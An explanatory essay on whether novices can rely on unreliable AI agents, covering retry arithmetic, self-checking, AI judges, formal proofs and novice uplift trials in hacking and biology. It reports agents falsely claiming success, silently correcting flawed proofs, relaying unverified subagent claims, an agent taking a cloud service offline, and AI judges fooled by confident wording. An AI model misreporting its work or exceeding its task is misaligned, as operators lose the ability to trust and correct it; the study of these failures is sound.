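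### Thirty tries

If another try is cheap, even a very unreliable agent can be enough for an operator who recognises success. Suppose the potter runs the 50-step job 30 times with the agent that completes it 7.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.077)³⁰ ≈ 91%.

But if all 30 shops look the same to her and she chooses at random, her chance of picking a working one is still 7.7%.

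Retrying is likely to get her a working shop only if she is very good at recognising failure. Suppose her test passes every good shop but catches only 80% of bad ones, and she keeps the first shop that passes. That shop will work only about 29% of the time, because bad shops are so common that most of those passing the test are bad. If the test catches 99% of bad shops, the figure rises to 89%. She may be able to test the checkout that accurately by seeing whether a payment arrives, but not by judging whether the site generally looks fine.

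The 91% figure holds only if the tries are independent, but agents in METR's tests often got the same result when they repeated a task. Suppose the agent always fails on half of such jobs and succeeds 15.4% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is still 7.7%, but the chance that at least one of 30 tries succeeds is only about 50%. An operator can make the tries less alike by changing the instructions or using a different agent, but an expert will probably know better what to change.

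### Which tasks allow another try

How much protection unreliability gives therefore depends on whether a novice can see failure, how soon it appears, and what a failed try costs in money, time or exposure. Some harmless tasks show how much the answers vary:

| Task | Can a novice see the failure? | How soon? | Cost of a failed try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a website to display the mugs | Yes | Within seconds | A few minutes and a small fee |
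| Backing up the shop's orders | Not without a test | Perhaps years later | Possibly all the orders |
| Filing a tax return | Usually not | Months or years later, if ever | Penalties and perhaps an investigation |
| Growing a moss culture in a school laboratory | Partly | After several weeks | Materials and several weeks |

The website display is the easiest case for a novice, because she can keep trying until the mugs appear. The backups are part of the same website, so a novice may be able to get only some parts of a single job right by trying again.

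An agent could prepare 30 drafts of the potter's tax return in an afternoon, but the potter can file only one and would find it hard to choose, because a wrong return looks much like a right one. A student interviewed for *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) accepted an inaccurate AI answer about unfamiliar tax law and concluded that judging such answers depends on understanding the field. The potter could use the figure that appears in the most drafts. This would help if the agent made a different mistake each time, but if it misread the same rule in most drafts, the most common figure would be wrong.

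Suppose each try at the moss culture takes six weeks and succeeds 7.7% of the time. A 36-week school year leaves room for six consecutive tries, with about a 38% chance of at least one success. A pupil could start 30 dishes at once, but if they all follow the same faulty instructions, they will probably all fail. The pupil can see that nothing has grown, but may not know which step went wrong several weeks earlier. Someone with more experience might have spotted the problem in the first few days.

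Human checks can be useful in a laboratory even when AI does most of the work. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a human worked with a team of AI agents on three experiments. The human caught only 12% of the worker agents' errors in two of them and 26% in the third. But while the agents often found problems through code and logs, the human could check whether the results made physical sense. That check needs scientific knowledge, so a novice would have had less to contribute.

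A failure can be obvious and still too damaging to repeat. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Nobody needed expertise to see that the service was down, but by then the damage was done. If each failed try has a one-in-ten chance of ending the whole project, an operator who recognises success and is willing to keep trying indefinitely has about a 45% chance of eventually succeeding with the agent that succeeds on 7.7% of tries.

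People can also choose tasks whose results they are able to check. The junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) decided whether to use AI largely based on whether they could verify the result, and were more cautious because mistakes had worse consequences for them. This makes novices safer users when their aims are honest. A criminal who only wants money could use the same rule to pick crimes where success is easy to see and failure has few consequences, but someone set on one particular harm has less choice.

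### Paying someone else to check

A novice who can't check the work could ask someone else to check it. A hired expert might find the wrong prices in minutes, but the potter would first have to know that the shop needed checking and find someone competent. If she can't judge the agent's work, she may not be able to judge the expert's either. She would also have to explain what she wanted, because a programmer who didn't know that her prices included tax might see nothing wrong with the checkout.

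The expert's time also costs money, and novices with agents can use a lot of it. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Asdaque, Haider and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,953 proposed code changes from 1,719 people working with AI agents. It concluded that less experienced contributors generated more code and left more of the checking to reviewers.

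A second agent can check the work more cheaply, and a criminal who used one would not have to show the plan to a stranger. The operator still has to tell it what a correct result would look like and decide what to do if the two agents disagree. General requests for a critique may not be enough. In Ma and colleagues' study, one participant had agents criticise each other's work and another asked the agent to compare its work with the list of requirements. Both handed in complete analyses that missed the flaw in the model. In *PROBE* (2026), which had agents search whole software projects for errors, the best set-up found only 20.8% of the bugs that the projects' maintainers had gone on to fix.

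## How well agents check their own work

In *PROBE*, agents that searched a finished project for bugs missed most of them. But an agent can also check each step before building on it, and redo the step if it looks wrong. The potter would benefit from checks she could not have made herself, provided the agent can recognise its own mistakes.

### Checking each step

Suppose again that the agent gets each step right with probability s. Now it checks every step, and the check catches a share c of the wrong ones but also rejects a share w of the right ones by mistake. The agent redoes each rejected step until a version passes. On any one try, the step is right and passes with probability s(1 − w), or is wrong and passes anyway with probability (1 − s)(1 − c). An accepted step is therefore right with probability

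s(1 − w) / [s(1 − w) + (1 − s)(1 − c)].

On the 50-step job, an agent that gets 95% of its steps right succeeds 7.7% of the time without a check. The table shows the effect of adding a check that wrongly rejects 5% of right steps. The last two columns again include the programmer, who recognises 80% of failed jobs, and the potter, who recognises 10%. The agent can still fix three in four of the failures they point out.

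| Wrong steps the check catches | Agent alone | With the programmer | With the potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 7.7% | 63% | 15% |
| 50% | 26% | 70% | 31% |
| 90% | 76% | 90% | 78% |
| 99% | 97% | 99% | 97% |

A check that catches half of the errors only narrows the checking gap from 48 percentage points to 39. One that catches 90% narrows it to 13 points, and one that catches 99% nearly closes it. The retries add little work. With a check that catches 90% of errors, the agent needs about 55 tries to complete the 50 steps, plus the work of checking.

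The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before the check, the odds that a step is right are 19 to 1. The check multiplies those odds by

(1 − w) / (1 − c),

which comes to 9.5 for a check that catches 90% of errors. If c and w are equal, the factor is 1, and the agent does extra work for no benefit. Too much suspicion also does harm. If the same check wrongly rejected half of the right steps, success would fall from 76% to 59%, because each time the agent redoes a right step it has another chance to get it wrong.

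### Errors the check never sees

So far, we have assumed that every wrong step is equally likely to be caught, which overstates how well agents check their own work. For example, an agent that misreads the potter's price list as excluding tax will add the tax, check the addition, and find it correct, however many times it repeats the check.

Suppose that 1% of accepted steps contain an error of this kind, which the check can never see. However well the check works on everything else, the chance of success on 50 steps cannot exceed

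0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

On a 100-step task, the chance of success is at most 37%. A 90% chance of success on 50 steps would require invisible errors in no more than about one step in 475.

Running a weak check several times or adding more agents helps only to the extent that the extra checks catch errors the first one missed. If two independent checks each catch half of the wrong steps, adding the second would raise success on the 50-step job from 26% to about 48%. If the second check misses exactly the same errors as the first, success stays at 26%.

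### Can AI judges recognise a false success?

Companies that run agents often have another AI model read the record and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1) on customer-service conversations, including some in which the agent had falsely reported success. Each judged the conversations under five sets of instructions.

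Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which the Princeton researchers also used for agents' confidence. AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

No judge scored above 0.65. If a judge with that score wrongly rejected 5% of correct steps, and its suspicion scores followed normal distributions, it would catch only about 14% of wrong steps. Success on the 50-step job would rise from 7.7% to just under 10%.

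The judges trusted confident language too much. Three of them gave failure scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, that were 0.27 to 0.36 lower when a conversation ended with an assurance of success than when it ended with an admission of failure, whatever had actually happened. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 0.64, when Advani removed the closing message. Adding a full specification of the task, which even the agent had not had, did not improve its result further.

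Advani also ran three judges on the AppWorld tasks, where agents send commands to apps and leave no closing message. The best judge scored 0.54. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because the test compared false successes with failures that the agent had admitted. The agent had failed in both cases, so even a perfect judge would have had little reason to be more suspicious of one than the other.

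A much simpler program did better. Advani trained it to spot false successes from the words and word pairs in an agent's messages, and it had an AUROC of about 0.83 on customer-service tasks not used in training. Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of conversations, the program finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the program's sample but nearly half of the judge's. When half of the conversations are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of them can find only about a fifth of the false successes. The AUROC comparison does not have this problem.

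The program needs examples from the setting where it will work. Its score fell to about 0.7 or below when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It would therefore be more useful to an airline, which has thousands of similar conversations to train it on, than to the potter, who has one shop. Confident wording can also mislead it. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, about 20–25% of the verdicts changed, for both the program and the judges.

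The models used as judges in these tests are now old, and a newer model did better on a different task. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications, which are exact statements of what a program should do, for programming contest problems. It then judged 527 of its own specifications against the original problem and a few worked examples. It caught 142 of the 191 that a set of tests had shown to be wrong, and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed.

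In the formula, these figures make c 74% and w 8%. If the model did as well on each step of the 50-step job, it would succeed about 48% of the time. That is much better than with no check, although the model still approved a quarter of its own wrong answers. Contest problems are short and self-contained, and they come with examples to compare against, so the result may not carry over to a shop. It also doesn't show how much judges have improved since Advani's tests, because those used a different task.

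An AI that reports few false alarms may still miss a lot. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for security flaws. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical and found 90.6% of them valid. A novice could therefore take such a warning seriously. But the figure doesn't measure how many flaws the model missed, so a lack of warnings doesn't show that the code is safe.

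### Adding more agents

Agents skip tedious work, so dividing the work among several of them might help. Smyth and colleagues tried this with six Claude and GPT models on the five review jobs in OverclaimBench. Each model did every job 20 times with instructions to use helper agents and 20 times with instructions to work alone, for 1,200 runs in all.

With helpers, agents opened 97% of files, up from 87%, and reported 70% of the planted defects, up from 50%. Claude Opus 5 reported 96% of the defects, up from 70%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 out of 600 to 195.

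Among the reviews that remained incomplete, however, the share with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94% with helpers. Helpers may have completed the reviews whose gaps the agent would otherwise have admitted, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that they made the agents less honest. Across all runs, misleading reports fell from about 276 in 600 to about 183. The operator was therefore better off with helpers, but had even less reason to expect a warning when a review was incomplete.

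A lead agent may also pass on its subagents' mistakes. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

In that experiment the helpers shared the work and did not have to check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested mutual checking more directly. A manager agent and eight programmer agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to make software that would catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No software could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

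Software from teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software from one such agent working alone. For Claude Opus 4.7, the difference was 36 points.

The researchers then required a reviewer to approve each programmer's part. They tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. None reliably closed the gap. The best arrangement combined written safety requirements with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file.

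The agents' records show that agents in teams were less likely to run the assembled software on real patient data and less likely to fix a harmful result when they saw one, which may explain the difference between teams and single agents. That difference shrank by 84% after the researchers allowed for whether any agent had tested the system, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The evidence for this explanation was weaker on a second task, a system for recommending news articles. The study also measures how Claude models trade safety against cost, which is different from how many errors they catch.

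Still, its explanation would apply to the potter's shop. A reviewer who looked only at the checkout code would find that it adds tax correctly. The error shows up when someone compares the checkout total with the price list, and each agent in a team may leave that comparison to another.

### Mistakes that models share

Advani's results give some reason to doubt that using a different company's model as the checker provides an independent opinion. The three judges that relied on confident language came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and they relied on it to a similar degree. An agent's persuasive false report would have had a fair chance of fooling all three.

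A check can also repeat the error it is supposed to catch. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), AI models wrote specifications for C programs, including faulty ones. A specification based on the written requirements should expose a faulty program, but the models produced a valid specification that matched the requirements for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Some specifications were too weak to catch the fault, but more often the model followed the faulty code and described what the program did instead of what it should have done.

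An agent may also describe a familiar system instead of the one it was given. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports a test in which Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across many computers using a well-known method called Raft. Claude produced essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. That model passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd.

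The agents in OverclaimBench that certified a faulty proof and silently corrected its bad step may have made a similar mistake. That step was also the only one in the file without a justification, yet the agents reported that every step had one. A reader could see that this was false without knowing any mathematics. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the agents recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file.

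If that is right, two models trained on the same textbooks could easily miss the same departure from them. None of these experiments measures how often two models miss the same error, so they can't show where the ceiling is. But they suggest it would be rash to multiply the success rates of several AI checkers as though they were independent.

It is sensible to have the second agent work out the answer before it sees the first agent's work. For example, it could calculate from the price list what a customer should pay for two mugs, then compare that with the checkout total. This would keep the first agent's code and confident report from influencing its calculation. But if both agents assumed the prices excluded tax, they would arrive at the same wrong total.

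### Running the code and proving it

External checks avoid some of these problems. The simplest is to run the program. Trying to restore an order would have shown that the potter's backup didn't work, however sure the agent was of its script.

Agents can now devise many such tests themselves. Anthropic built an agent that works out how software should behave and then writes tests for it. It found a real bug in NumPy, a widely used numerical computing library, but proposed the wrong fix. People later traced the bug to an unstable calculation. A test can show that something is broken without showing how to fix it, so tests improve d in the operator's formula more than r.

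A test also covers only the cases that somebody tries, while a formal proof can cover every case. If the proof is written in a language such as Lean, a small, well-understood program can check that each step follows from the ones before it. Confident wording and fatigue don't affect this check.

Checking each step by computer can almost stop errors from compounding. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, working largely on its own for 11 days. The proof runs to 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. If Claude had written those theorems without any check and got each one right 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them were right would have been less than one in a trillion. The checker rejects a wrong proof, and the agent tries again.

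Similar methods work on ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code for the project. No person could read that much code, but a computer checks it, so nobody has to.

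According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply only to 239 small test programs built from the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes and in a simplified model of the computer. Within those limits, the programs will finish without a crash or a memory error. The proofs do not show whether the libraries do what their users want.

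### Is it the right thing to prove?

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, point out that this doesn't settle whether the formal model matches the real program, or whether the theorem expresses what people wanted from the program. When an AI writes the model, the theorem and the proof, the proof can pass the checker even if the model and the theorem are wrong.

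In one reported test, an AI had to translate into Lean the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

Such mistranslations are common. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an agent translated 227 mathematical statements into Lean. Of the results, 198 (87%) were valid Lean, but only 131 (58%) met the researchers' standard for expressing the original meaning. People who checked 67 valid but rejected translations agreed with the rejection in 54 cases and judged the other 13 faithful, so the standard was slightly too strict. Counting those 13 as correct raises the share of faithful translations to 63%.

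The agent had a larger gap between valid and faithful translations than any of the seven single-attempt systems. It used error messages to repair its work, and some repairs produced valid Lean that no longer stated the intended theorem. This is a general danger of retrying until a check passes.

The operator therefore still has to judge whether the agent tested or proved the right thing. This is easier when someone can state the goal briefly. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and anyone who knows what a power is can compare it with the statement Claude proved without reading the other 13 million lines. The shop would need separate statements about prices, refunds, stock, backups and much else, and the potter might not think of many of them.

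She could easily judge some of those statements. She wouldn't need to know programming to check "A customer who buys one mug pays the price in the spreadsheet," and she would notice if the agent had written "plus tax" at the end. If the agent asked her to confirm a few sentences like this, she would be answering questions about her business, where she is the expert, rather than about code.

A novice wouldn't understand other statements. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several programs use at once. Before anyone can prove that it works, someone has to decide which operations must never be interrupted and what happens if the computer runs out of memory. If the novice has to approve those decisions, she again has a document that she can't assess.

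Formal methods can still help when nobody has reviewed the statements. Tolmach and Klaus report that the head of Claude Code had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal version of one of Anthropic's own programs, and the exercise led to 16 sets of corrections. The bugs were real whether or not the formal version was accurate in every detail. But finding them does not establish that the program has no others.

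### How fast checking is improving

Progress is clearest where a computer can check the answer. Tolmach and Klaus recall that the proof of seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, took years of expert work. Mathematicians had been collaborating since 2024 to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean before Claude did it in 11 days. On such work, an agent's own doubts about its answer hardly matter, and the limit is how many attempts it can make.

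Agents' judgement of their own work has improved less evenly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared the Princeton tests' 15 models, which were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. They measured calibration (whether agents succeed about as often as their stated confidence implies) and discrimination (how well that confidence separates successes from failures).

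An agent can be well calibrated but unable to tell its successes from its failures. If it succeeds on 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence won't help a novice decide which results to check.

Calibration improved noticeably over the two years. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks but showed no clear improvement on open-ended questions, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Some of the gain in calibration may not reflect better self-assessment. An agent that always reports 95% confidence becomes better calibrated when its success rate rises from 40% to 80%, even though it is no better at identifying which tasks it fails.

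The two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, and the researchers used only one set-up for each. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that companies have deliberately trained for calibration. If so, similar training might improve discrimination. Outside these benchmarks, Anthropic noticed better self-reflection in Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 than in Sonnet 4 when it used them to look for bugs, but all three models date from 2025.

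More capable models are not reliably better at checking work in teams. Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five models that Srinivasan and colleagues tested. It had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, where the gap for Sonnet 4.6 was only about 1 point, but the smallest gap on the news task, at 3 points. How a model behaved alone, or in a team on one task, did not predict how it would behave in a team on another.

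Skill at formal work also doesn't guarantee a faithful translation of what people want. In the tests that produced the impossible algebra, according to Tolmach and Klaus, all the specially trained translation systems silently corrected some false statements, and those that were best at translating true statements did it most. A mathematician who has made a slip might welcome a silent correction, but it hides the error from an operator who relies on the check to find it.

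Outsiders have a hard time tracking any of this from one model to the next. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the technical reports for major models after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6. Some gave scores for factual accuracy, but none measured whether the model's confidence matched how often it was right.

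## What controlled studies of novices found

Even when an agent checks its own work, the person supervising it can discard a correct result or act on a wrong one. Several research groups have studied this by giving novices a hard task and comparing those who had an AI model with those who had only the internet. Most of these studies used chatbots from 2025, so their results are better evidence about novices who do the work themselves with AI advice than about novices who delegate it to an agent.

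### Chatbots and hacking exercises

In RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute, 157 people attempted computer-security exercises between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI. The exercises included three complete attacks, each made up of a chain of questions.

Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, novices with AI had a completion rate 18 percentage points higher than novices without it. For participants with a technical background, the difference was 5 points. This could mean that AI helps the least skilled people most, but the groups were small. If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, and the 18-point gain would have a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The 13-point difference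 between the two gains is even less certain.

If the 13 points are real, the gap between technical participants and novices was 13 points smaller with AI than without it. The 13 points don't measure the gap that remained with AI, which is needed to estimate the checking gap.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and suggests that AI gave people basic skills, or the motivation, to carry on. Refusals may have lowered the results, since half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

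The trial shows little about whether novices can recognise failure, because people generally know when they haven't solved an exercise of this kind. Even with a chatbot's help, the novices mostly couldn't turn a failed attempt into a working one. In the formula for the operator's chance of success, that is a problem with r (repair) rather than d (recognition).

### The same exercises without the novices

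RAND's participants had eight hours for exercises that Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, later solved in under an hour each and for less than $20 in total. Sperisen and colleagues ran the agent themselves and report no new group of novices, so the result doesn't show that novices went from failing to succeeding. The comparison also can't show how much each change contributed, because the models were newer, the agent carried out the steps, and no novices took part.

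The researchers' simple prompts imitated a novice's reasonably well, but the researchers knew more than a novice would. They knew that the exercises had solutions because they had run the earlier trial. They could also tell when a process had hung, which many of the first-time users whom Shome and colleagues watched could not. A novice can learn in a few minutes to restart a stuck program, so this difference probably matters less than the agent's skill, but nobody has tested that.

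The reported cost and times may also be too low. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on progress a different model had already made against the same target. They treat this as a security finding, since a real attacker could also exploit a half-repaired system. But if that run contributed to the headline figures, an attack on an untouched target would take somewhat longer and cost somewhat more than reported.

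None of this makes it likely that a novice with Claude Code would fail these exercises, but it limits what we can conclude from them about other tasks. Success was obvious, the targets did not defend themselves, and another attempt cost a few dollars, so the inference from "the agent can do it" to "a novice can do it" was about as safe as it could be. That inference would be much weaker for a task like the potter's backups.

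A hacking competition produced different findings on who benefits from AI agents. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports results from the training company Hack The Box for 1,078 teams, 120 of which used agents. Over three days and 36 challenges, the teams with agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall, but elite teams completed up to 4.1 times as many. Less skilled teams had weaker results.

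Teams also knew when they had solved one of these challenges, so the elite teams' extra gain can't have come from being better at recognising success. They may have chosen challenges better, given the agent a useful hint when it was stuck, or run several agents at once. If so, experts keep an advantage even when everyone can see whether the agent succeeded. But the teams chose whether to use agents, and the elite teams that used them may have been the strongest elite teams to begin with.

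In the RAND study, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants, while in the competition experts gained more. Time might explain some of the difference, since RAND allowed eight hours and the competition allowed three days. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that AI evens out skill differences when people have little time and favours experts when they have plenty. The switch from chatbots to agents is an equally good explanation.

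### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks chosen to represent the laboratory skills involved in producing a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the AI models ran without their usual safety filters.

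Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Forecasters had predicted that 27% would complete them with AI and 12% without it.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The ratio between the two completion rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 2.6.

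The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in cell culture, which 69% of the AI group completed, compared with 55% of the other group. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session (80% versus 63%). When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

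AI also seems to have helped people get further before they failed. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Still, it resembles the early gains in RAND's trial, and compounding explains how such gains could disappear by the end. If a workflow has ten steps and AI raises the chance of passing each one from 75% to 78%, the chance of completing it rises from 5.6% to 8.3%, or about two more people in a group of 77.

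#### Wrong advice

In one task, participants had to choose materials for assembling DNA, and the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests sooner than those without it but were no more likely to request the right materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to know what to ask next. This fits the results but remains a hypothesis, because they did not measure how often participants spotted bad advice.

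Failing to spot bad advice can't be the whole explanation. Participants in the same task had a good external check, because they could send in samples for sequencing every day and get results within 24 hours. They could also retry as often as time allowed, yet far fewer succeeded than the researchers had expected. Like RAND's participants, many must have known that something was wrong but been unable to fix it.

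Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Videos show what a technique should look like, so they may have helped people check their work as well as do it.

Chatbots can also assess photographs, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Some researchers think this suggests that users with more training would have done better. But in the trial, neither heavier AI use nor more uploaded images predicted success in cell culture, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

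#### Smaller and less public studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory with more encouraging results for AI. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a result at least that favourable would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped people who got stuck, so the study did not measure what novices could do unaided.

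While preparing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech. It frequently told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A complete novice could recognise this mistake at once, whereas a plausible but wrong quantity would have been much harder to catch. The errors that researchers notice novices rejecting may therefore make novices seem better at checking than they are.

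The UK AI Security Institute reached a more worrying conclusion than Active Site did. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, compared with using the internet alone. The first finding does not contradict Active Site's, because novices "can succeed" even if only one in twenty does. The second is about written plans, which AI has consistently helped novices with more than it has helped them with laboratory work.

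### When the model does better alone

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The study was run by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for those with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper reports the improvement as 4.16 times, which is a ratio of odds.

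On one of the eight sets of tasks, participants scored no higher with AI (53%) than without it (58%). This was the only set for which the researchers gave everyone the published paper containing the key method. AI may have helped so much on the other sets partly because it found information that the group without AI lacked.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests where the study had scores for experts. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on several of the same tests. The experts also worked without AI, so the study can't show whether they would have used the same models better than the novices did.

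The researchers did test the models without any novice:

| Test | Novices with AI | AI alone | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology techniques | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% | not reported |
| Work with human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 31.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard general questions) | 27.8% | 10.7% (average model), 21.1% (best model) | not reported |

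On the first two tests, a person who simply copied the model's answer would have done much better than the novices who worked with it for an hour. About 83% of the novices tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Yet those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

#### How a checker can make things worse

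The formula for the operator's chance of success needs another term for the good work that an operator spoils. Let b be the share of right answers that the operator rejects or changes for the worse. The chance of ending up with a right answer is then

p + (1 − p) × d × r − p × b.

The operator improves on the AI only if the errors repaired outnumber the right answers spoiled, which means

(d × r) / b > p / (1 − p).

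When the AI is right half of the time, the operator improves on its accuracy only if he corrects a larger share of its wrong answers than he spoils of its right ones. When it is right 90% of the time, the share he corrects has to be more than nine times the share he spoils, and at 99% it has to be more than 99 times.

On the earlier figures for d and r, the potter repairs 7.5% of failed jobs. With an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, she would do better to accept everything if her interference spoils more than one good job in 120. The programmer repairs 60% of failed jobs, so intervening does more good than harm unless it spoils more than about one good job in 15. With an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, the programmer's limit falls to one in 165.

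The table roughly follows this pattern. People helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models were usually wrong and had few correct answers for people to change. They made no difference on the pathogen test, and they made results worse on the two tests where the models did best. But the Humanity's Last Exam test had only 18 questions, each answered by one participant, and a few participants found some of the questions posted online. One or two answers could account for the participants' lead over the best model.

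The scoring may have made people's interference look worse than it was. The molecular biology questions ask people to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten, and one wrong choice makes the whole answer wrong. Someone who starts with correct answers to six-statement questions and wrongly changes one statement in ten will spoil 47% of them. That alone would lower a score of 49% to about 26%, very close to what the novices got. Small, well-meant changes can therefore do great harm when every part has to be right, as in a long task where one wrong step ruins the result.

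Rejecting right answers is only one possible cause. Zhang and colleagues present the molecular biology and LAB-Bench scores as examples of the best model's performance, but the novices had no way of knowing which model was best. Some may have asked a weaker one or left out part of the question. An expert who used the models in these ways would also have lost marks, so the result is evidence about how people use AI as well as how well they can judge biology. The scores on these written tests come from just ten people, however.

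The novices caught some errors. Responses written with AI were 37 percentage points more likely to show that someone had corrected a major mistake, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 67 points. The novices also had good reason to keep checking, because when participants with AI said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time.

#### Taking the person out

An agent gives its operator fewer chances to interfere than a chatbot does. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents working alone on three computer-based biology tasks, including writing code to run laboratory robots. Every agent scored higher than the median expert on all three. In three follow-up experiments, code from OpenAI's o4-mini-high ran on a real robot and produced the intended DNA. The agents were weaker where the task required new reasoning rather than published knowledge.

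Zhang and colleagues had used one of the same tasks in their study, where novices scored 78% on it with AI and 17% without. Here too, the novices may mainly have let the AI write the code. Robots that do the pipetting would let novices hand over some physical work as well, but someone would still have to stock the machine and notice when it jams.

### How the results bear on the three views

In the laboratory trial, participants who used AI received some wrong advice and hardly any of them finished, which gives some support to the view that an agent's unreliability limits novices. But the internet group, which got no advice from AI, finished about as rarely, so the work may be hard for beginners whoever advises them. The trial had no third group with a human expert on the phone, which would have shown how much of the failure came from bad advice.

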